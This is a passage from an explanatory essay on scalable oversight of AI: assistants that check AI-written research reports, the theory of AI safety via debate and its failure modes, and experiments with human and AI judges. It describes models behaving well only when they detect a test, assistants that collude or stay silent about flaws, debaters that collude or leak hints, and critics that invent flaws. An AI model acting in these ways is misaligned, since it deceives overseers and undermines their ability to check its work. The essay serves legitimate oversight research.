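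Sending unclear work back is more powerful than it first appears, because an overseer can demand work that comes with a proof that it is sound. For programs, formal verification tools can check a proof that the code meets a written specification. Wentworth doubts that these tools help much in practice, because writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for advice or for most research.

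### Flaws that nobody recognises

Overseers would be in a strong position if every important flaw could be demonstrated in a way people could follow. One commenter on Wentworth's post had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise a trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. None of the attacks he had seen took a lot of expertise or time to recognise as plausible.

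The reply was that he wouldn't expect to see a flaw that fools everybody even after someone has pointed it out, because such a flaw never gets into anyone's collection of examples. The absence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

The first commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. This seems sensible, because the search should turn up flaws that are very hard to confirm even if it misses ones that are impossible to confirm. He also pointed out that in software, if people can't follow Alice's explanation of a vulnerability, she can prove her point by breaking into the system. That makes software one of the best cases for assisted oversight, but a poor guide to subjects where no such demonstration is possible.

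A participant in the same thread argued that people can fail even when an opponent points out the error, citing juries as notoriously unreliable although each side has a lawyer to attack the other's case. Nobody in the thread gave figures, and another participant suggested other explanations, such as courts explaining the rules badly or jurors ignoring them. Supporting the argument would require cases in which a lawyer correctly identified an error and the jury sincerely tried to follow the explanation but could not.

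The experiments by Jones and colleagues are more informative because some participants rejected a correct answer even after the AI argued for it. The questions were short puzzles with definite answers. Long arguments can be harder to judge, because even the debaters may be unable to find the faulty step. This problem for debate is known as obfuscated arguments.

### Four conditions for useful help

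An assistant protects the overseer from a hidden flaw only if it finds and reports the flaw and the overseer can follow the evidence. The overseer eventually has to stop checking and decide, so they also need to know how reassured to be when the assistant reports nothing.

A misleading research report shows how each of these can fail. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to test whether a new model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The agent runs its tests and concludes that the model is safe. But the agent has stored one of the main tests in a file called `scheming_test.py`. The model can read the file name, which reveals that it is being tested, so it behaves well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives this file name as an example of a mistake that an AI might make and a human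 researcher probably wouldn't.

Human reviewers may miss it for the same reason, since people tend to look for the mistakes that people make. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to make the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. An AI assistant may be better at finding the file name, but one that shares its training with the agent that wrote the report may also miss it. An assistant with different training would help, though it could still overlook the same things if its training data were similar. An agent that wanted to mislead the developer would also choose a less obvious clue. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle signs that a human reviewer would never check.

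The assistant might find the clue and keep quiet. It could be colluding with the agent, or its training may have taught it that developers prefer good news. Developers can test for this by planting flaws they know the assistant can find and counting how many it reports. But rewarding it for every criticism would encourage false ones. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that independent researchers studied models similar to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. They found that the models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but imaginary ones in code that has already been fixed. If the assistant lists the file name among 300 imaginary problems, the developer may never get to it. Asking for a witness with each criticism would remove many of the false ones.

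In this case, someone with little knowledge of AI could understand the evidence. The developer renames the file, runs the test again and sees whether the model behaves worse. If the model behaves just as well, the report could still be false, because some other clue may have shown the model that it was being tested.

Other misleading reports can't be exposed by a single piece of evidence. Suppose the agent ran five tests, each of which would pass a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests' errors were independent, a scheming model would pass all five only once in 100,000 attempts. If the tests all had the same weakness, it could pass all five once in ten attempts. A report that assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 10,000, even though it gave every test result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues regard this kind of error as especially hard to supervise, because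 someone has to judge how far the tests depend on the same assumptions, and people make systematic errors in such judgments. An assistant could raise the problem, but there might be no single experiment that would settle it.

The overseer may also lack the background to follow a criticism. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs debated it for them and broke the task into small parts. He expects assisted evaluation to be considerably easier for AI research at the level of the best human experts, because people already judge work at that level.

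The remaining question is what overseers can conclude when the assistant reports no problems. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked how overseers would know when to stop if they can trust an AI to point out problems but not to say that everything is fine. They would fix one problem, ask again and fix the next.

The answer depends on how often the assistant speaks up when there is something to find. Let *p* be the share of reports that are misleading and *r* the share of those on which the assistant reports the flaw. If it never criticises a sound report, the chance that a report is misleading after the assistant has said nothing is

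$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose 20% of reports are misleading, and the assistant finds the flaw in 90% of these and discloses 90% of the flaws it finds. Then *r* is 81%, and if the assistant raises no objection, the chance that a report is misleading falls from 20% to about 4.5%. If the agent has learned what the assistant looks for, so that the assistant finds only 20% of the flaws, that chance falls only to 17%. In both cases, the overseer sees only that the assistant raised no objection.

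Planted flaws help only if they are as well hidden as the real ones. A developer who measured 81% on ordinary mistakes and applied that figure to a deliberate deceiver would be far too confident. In most sciences later work would expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Where the assistant's failure to report a flaw is weak evidence that there is none, the developer also needs evidence about the agent that wrote the report, such as how it behaves on tasks with known answers and whether its internal activity shows signs of dishonesty.

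## In theory, can two opposing AIs lead a weaker judge to the truth?

An assistant that reports no flaw may be hiding one it found. Debate is meant to give an AI a reason to reveal such flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, and their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The AIs are trained on the judge's verdicts, and afterwards a developer can use an AI's opening answer without running the debate.

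In one example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday, with the first arguing for Alaska and the second for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the AIs chose to contest, not a full comparison of the two places. Whether this works depends on the researchers' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question that could have different answers in different settings.

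### Finding one false page in 1,024

Suppose an AI, the claimant, says that a 1,024-page record contains 312 errors, when the true number is 311. The judge has time to read only one page. The claimant must state a subtotal for each half of the record, and the subtotals must add up to 312. A second AI, the challenger, picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds one page remains.

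| Rounds completed | Pages in dispute | Errors claimed | Errors actually there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 312 | 311 |
| 1 | 512 | 150 | 149 |
| 2 | 256 | 77 | 76 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For any range of pages *R*, let *e*(*R*) be the claimed number of errors minus the true number. If the claimant splits *R* into halves *A* and *B*, then

$$e(R) = e(A) + e(B)$$

If the left side is not zero, at least one term on the right is not zero either. The claimant can shift the discrepancy between the halves, or claim five errors too many in one and four too few in the other, but at least one subtotal will be wrong. A challenger that knows the true counts can therefore pick a half with a false subtotal each round until only one page is left, and the judge can count the errors on that page. If the total and the subtotals are true, the challenger has no false half to pick. The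 judge does ten additions and reads one page. Ten more rounds would be enough for a record of more than a million pages.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. It works only if the claimant commits to both subtotals before the challenger chooses, since otherwise the claimant could put the discrepancy in whichever half the challenger ignored. Commitment also mattered in their small experiment, in which two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest program won 74.4% of debates when its opponent could change its claimed digit during the debate, and 88.9% when the opponent had to name its false digit at the start.

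### What the mathematical result assumes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle any question that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means that the work grows with, for instance, the square of the question's length and doesn't double with every added symbol. If an AI supplies a witness, the judge can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that debate extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in many board games belongs to this class if the length of the games is limited.

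The claimant should win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge's fast procedure and each *x* is a statement by one of the AIs. The formula means that the claimant has an opening statement such that, whatever the challenger replies, the claimant can answer, and so on until the judge accepts. No single witness can show that a piece of work has no flaws, but debate gets around this by having the challenger look for flaws. If the challenger searches perfectly, its failure to find a flaw proves that there isn't one.

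The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that someone has designed the judge's procedure for the problem at hand. So the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary person could judge an ordinary argument this way. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and the lesson they draw is that the judge's weakness need not limit what the AIs can teach it.

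### When nobody can find the error

The halving procedure breaks down if the challenger knows that the total is wrong but not where. Suppose both AIs work from the same list of page counts, which has one wrong entry, and the challenger knows the correct total from another source. It has to guess which half to dispute. Its chance of ending on the faulty page is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

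In the other 1,023 cases the judge reads a page with a correct count and rules for the claimant. A judge who picked a page at random would be just as likely to find the faulty one, so the debate has not helped.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post, *Debate update*. They had tested debate with human judges and human debaters and fixed several problems with the rules. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*, they then found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

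A mathematical version of the problem uses the product of two huge primes, which nobody can factor in practice. One AI could claim that this number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that none contains a factor. Both AIs could run a fast test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. They would then know that some range contains a factor, but neither could say which.

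In this case the challenger could show the judge the test. The problem is more serious when the judge can't check what the challenger knows, for example because the knowledge comes from patterns learned across millions of documents. The judge can't take the challenger's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could make the same claim about any true argument of that length.

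### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to demand arguments in which an honest challenger can always find the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the claimant to write out every step. The challenger reads the whole argument and names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the 1,024-page record, the claimant would list a count for each page and keep a running total. The challenger would compare the list with the pages and point to one line.

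The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest AI. The honest AI needs only somewhat more computation than working through the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the prime number example, the claimant could no longer rely on claims about broad ranges. It would have to write a line for each possible factor, which is more lines than any computer could produce.

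Many arguments include steps that depend on human opinion, so the procedure allows for uncertain judgments. For example, the claimant AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a flaw in the study's methods. It must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

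This version of the proof requires that small changes in human opinion don't change the conclusion much. If the probability of a "yes" changes by some amount at each step, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount, where *K* is a number that measures the sensitivity. Under this condition, an honest claimant wins at least three fifths of the time and a dishonest one at most two fifths. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap.

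The number of human ratings depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step under the published protocol's constants. Researchers often choose constants that make a proof easier, so a practical version would probably need far fewer. But *K* can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the procedure saves no human effort.

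Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the AIs can predict human judgments very accurately, and that people could check the full argument given enough time. The second assumption excludes some of the cases where overseers most want help, in which an AI reaches a correct answer but cannot break it down into steps a person could follow.

A later paper works out how little of such an argument the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, treat the argument as a computation made of simple logical steps. The claimant writes down the result of every step and the challenger gives the number of the faulty one. The judge reads that number, the step's result and the two inputs to it. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

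$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or yes-or-no symbols. That is 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 for about a million. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters again, so it doesn't deal with errors that the challenger can't find. It also counts how much the judge reads, which for human judges may matter less than how hard the material is to understand.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Writing everything out gives up much of the appeal of the original proposal, in which the AIs go straight to the disputed point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the repeated division but no longer ask the challenger to locate the error. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and the claimant becomes a prover:

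1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover divides its argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

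The prover gets a reward when the estimator's figures are inconsistent between rounds, or differ from the human's verdict, in the direction the prover predicted. The reward is proportional to the error, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover also gets a reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's.

In the earlier example, a list has one wrong entry that nobody can locate. The estimator is confident that the total is wrong, so the prover earns almost nothing for claiming it. The estimator then says that exactly one half contains the error and gives each half a 50% chance. After the next division, each part has a 25% chance, and after ten rounds the remaining page has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The judge reads that page and finds that its count is correct. The challenger would have lost the debate under the halving rules, but the estimator was off by only 1 in 1,024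 and loses almost nothing.

The proof shows that, for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot on average tell apart from the truth. The estimator needs not much more computation than the prover, as long as each division produces only a few claims. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims each division produces. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

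A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true total. It can insist that the total is false but give each page only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the wrong one, so its error about any page is tiny. An honest prover then has no large error to expose. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

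In their example of a stable argument, two thirds of published studies found a drug effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A claim that 600 studies are all sound fails if any one is flawed, so its ρ is 600. An exact count is fragile in the same way. Splitting the count in half gives a ρof only 2, but repeating the split over ten rounds raises this to 1,024. Under the proof's bound, a developer might need about 1,024 debates to get a useful training signal, which is no better than picking pages at random.

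Stability matters only for accepting true claims. When an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but a true one may fail as well, so the overseer loses useful answers without being misled. This seems acceptable in subjects such as medicine, where a conclusion that depends on every detail being right is suspect anyway. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check.

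Other limits matter more for an overseer who has to rely on the result. An honest prover must know the answer to every smaller claim that its argument uses. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question can still be wrong. Although the proof shows that a good estimator exists, its method for building one requires the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way, and only experiments can show whether it does. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

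### A judge who makes mistakes

The proofs about debate mostly treat human judgment as the standard of what is correct, but real judges are less dependable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A judge also has to accept that one exposed flaw can settle the debate. But a judge who has heard a moving point and a weak one may keep believing the moving point even after the challenger shows that the weak one was misleading.

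In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) include human mistakes in the theory. They study a person questioning a single AI, with no opposing AI to help. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. The AI's explanations don't count as evidence by themselves.

The guarantee depends on two error rates. The first is how often a check passes even though the claim is false. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and violates just one, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in *J* chance of exposing the problem. The second is how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, for instance by misreading a room number.

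Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time. If the person judging makes no mistakes, five checks let through about 3% of false claims. If the person gets one check in ten wrong, up to about 5% of false claims get through, and a true claim passes all five checks only 59% of the time, even if the AI answers every question properly. Adding more checks would catch more false claims but reject more true ones. Breaking a long argument into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the extra chances for error.

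The theory takes both rates as given, so they have to be found some other way. For a schedule, choosing the requirement at random fixes the chance of exposing a conflict, whatever the AI says. No comparable calculation exists for most advice. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second AI played the human, but these can't measure how often real people make mistakes.

Debate avoids some of this trade-off because the judge makes one decisive check instead of many. In the 1,024-page example, a program could do the additions and the person would only have to count the errors on one page. But a judge who miscounts the errors on that page gives the win to the wrong AI.

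### Correct verdicts that reveal something else

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, an AI can mislead it about something else by choosing which true evidence to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An AI can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge gets the right answer about safety but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody has debated. The opposing AI has little reason to object, because the suggestion doesn't affect who wins.

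What they prove is narrower than this example. They analyse the version of debate in which a claimant reports a probability at each step and the challenger objects to inaccurate ones. The claimant shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. Each shift is too small for a successful objection, so the claimant's chance of winning barely changes, but over many steps the pattern can reveal the fact. Up to a ceiling, the amount of information grows at least in proportion to

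$$\Delta^2 T$$

where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. At *K* = 1, the shifts that the proof treats as safe for the claimant are smaller than 1 in 2,400. The proof therefore guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps. It also measures what someone could learn from the transcript. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the hint or come to believe anything false.

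Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger object when reports lean the same way over a series of steps, even if no single report is far off. The smallest lean this can expose shrinks with the square root of the number of steps examined, so 100 steps would expose a lean a tenth the size of one detectable in a single step, but the judge has to check more steps. The test works because the protocol defines what an unbiased report would be. In an ordinary argument, people can disagree about which facts a fair summary would include, so a similar test would be much harder to design.

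### When competition brings out the facts

Economists studied rival advisers long before anyone proposed debates between AIs. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the decision-maker can verify what they disclose. They found that the effect of competition depends on the decision-maker. One who reasons strategically and knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. For example, a client who knows that brokers earn different fees can treat a broker's silence about fees as a bad sign.

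Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who lacks this knowledge or sophistication. Two brokers who both sell high-fee funds might attack each other's past returns and never mention fees. Competition can still work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A broker who gains whenever the client turns down a rival's fund has an incentive to reveal the rival's fee. Debate is meant to create such opposition by making one AI's win the other's loss. This is useful because a human judging a more capable AI will often not know which facts to ask about.

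Collusion would remove the opposition that debate relies on. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but pointed out that the AIs could then agree on consistent lies. An AI that hacked the debate software could also arrange for both sides to win. Opposition also doesn't help much if the claimant is so much stronger that the challenger can't refute its lies. Developers can equalise the AIs' strength by using two copies of the same model, but the copies are likely to share blind spots and may find it easier to collude.

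*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores protocols that use only one AI, which would then have no other AI to collude with. The overseer would have to get all the assurance from questioning that AI, with no rival that gains by exposing it.

Evidence that nobody can verify is a problem even when the AIs are truly opposed. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, reading the last page of the record settles the dispute only if the judge can be sure the page is genuine. A claimant that could forge it would win with a false total, however well the challenger had chosen each half.

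## Do AI debaters and critics improve judgment in experiments?

To test debate with real judges, researchers use questions that have known answers but that the judge cannot easily answer alone. They compare judges who read a debate with judges who get no help, or with judges in a consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50%, so consultancy is easy to beat. Open consultancy is a tougher comparison because the AI argues for the answer it considers correct, and believing a capable AI is often a good strategy.

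People with AI assistance can be more accurate than they are alone but less accurate than the AI itself. Suppose a person answers 55% of questions correctly alone and 70% after consulting an AI that gets 75% right by itself. The person would have done better by copying the AI's answers. These figures also don't measure how well the person would do if the AI were trying to mislead them.

### Hidden texts and real gaps in ability

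Many early experiments used reading comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read and quote the text, but the judge could not see it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and its human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

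When a debater quotes the decisive passage, the judge learns a fact they were already able to understand, so giving them the text would have worked about as well. This is a fair model of an overseer who has no time to read thousands of pages, but not of one who needs an argument they can check because they can read every line of a program and still not see what is wrong with it.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the reading experiments weakened once the judge could see the passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, used weaker AIs as judges, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

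### Code and logic with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues gave a weaker AI judge the whole problem and a stronger AI's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems, graded by running tests, and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. In open consultancy, the stronger AI defended its own answer, and in debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither AI had to argue for a position it would have rejected.

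They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger model / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
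| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

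Debate helped the pairs in which the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the two pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited. The larger Qwen models were 8.5 points apart and gained from debate, while the gpt-oss models were 8.7 points apart and did not.

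Those two judges also mostly stopped checking the problem for themselves. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which judges reached the right verdict and found that the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as one witness's opinion. In the pairs that benefited, the judges usually kept checking. With five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of a better critic, a more careful judge and generally stronger models.

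When debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. A developer who trains a model on such verdicts would reward fewer mistakes.

Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict without rebuttals as with them 94% to 99% of the time. This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the exchange matters because it narrows a long dispute to one checkable point. But a single failing input can expose a faulty program, so rebuttals had little to add in these tasks. They may matter more for long arguments.

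In the successful pairs, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of their critics' scores. Debate made these judges better than they were alone, but a developer could have done nearly as well by adopting the critic's opinion. A judge that checks each objection might resist a dishonest critic, but the experiment included only sincere ones.

### Debates with human judges

Rahman and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half agreed with the scientific consensus, and half were sceptical of it. Participants questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. The AIs had reference sources, so part of the benefit may have come from the evidence they supplied, as in the hidden-text experiments.

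*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no special access to the answers. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one of five versions of the experiment, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

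| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, and consultancy did not help overall. But among the sceptics in Rahman's study, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. For people with mainstream views, debate was valuable largely because they usually kept their correct beliefs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

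Chance could account for about half of Carro's 16-point gain. The debate group began below 50% on two-choice questions, so answering at random would have raised their average to 50%. After the debate, they scored only about 8 points above that.

More encouragingly, participants were right more often when they were confident after a debate. In a larger group of Carro's participants who had read debates, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the others for further review, although only 28% of answers met that threshold. Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no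 further improvement.

Developers would often prefer AI judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, but the evidence that debate helps AI judges is mixed. On Carro's questions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a procedure will help an AI judge because it helps people.

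Several AIs weaker than the debaters scored around 85% before reading any debate, while people reached 58% after reading one. The comparison is loose because Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs. Still, someone who only wanted the right answer would probably have done better by asking one of the weaker AIs.

### Does the person add anything to the AI?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together on difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

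In Study 1, each of 192 people answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. Everyone received advice on cross-examining the AI, such as asking for specific facts or posing each option as a separate true-or-false question.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The AI alone scored 75%, so people would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. Telling some of them about a possible bonus made no clear difference.

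Each participant faced one question that the AI had got wrong when asked directly. Only 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, fewer than guessing would be expected to produce. In 20 of these 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant noticed that the AI had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. It did not clearly improve accuracy overall.

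These people may have needed more time and better sources. In Study 2, 106 paid freelancers each received 48 questions. For each question, they read a written answer from GPT-4, again correct 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Participants in Study 2 | Average accuracy |
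|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggested checks and web research | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |

The suggested checks gave no benefit. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Receiving the checks made people trust the AI somewhat less when it was right but didn't change their trust when it was wrong.

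Web research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the opening words before choosing an option. Someone who looked up those words and found the explanation correct might well have trusted the whole answer more, even though both options began with the same words.

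Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove this effect. Scores varied much more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the others. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI help makes the best researchers less accurate, but the result makes that worth testing.

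The models in these studies are old, and a current AI would get more of the questions right. Deferring to it would be more sensible on average, but an overseer who defers would still accept its remaining errors. Debate could reduce the bias if the judge didn't know which answer the AI preferred. That is hard to arrange for some important questions, such as whether a model is safe, because the judge can easily guess what the model would claim.

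An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That is a sensible way to combine knowledge, but it requires people to know things the AI doesn't, which becomes rarer as AIs improve.

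A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose findings Recchia and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. It combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When people oversee highly capable systems, the AI is usually better at the task.

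### Critics that invent flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) showed that AI criticism helps people find flaws in summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) showed the same for AI-written code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so using a larger model both to do the work and to criticise it does not obviously favour the overseer.

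How often critics invent flaws seems to depend partly on their incentives. Elasky's critics were free to agree with the proposed answer, and when they made mistakes, they had mostly failed to object. Their debates also exposed mismatches between the tests and the written task in another coding benchmark. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also spot a hidden confound in a scientific experiment, but they tested only tasks with checkable answers.

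Training a critic to win gives it a different incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

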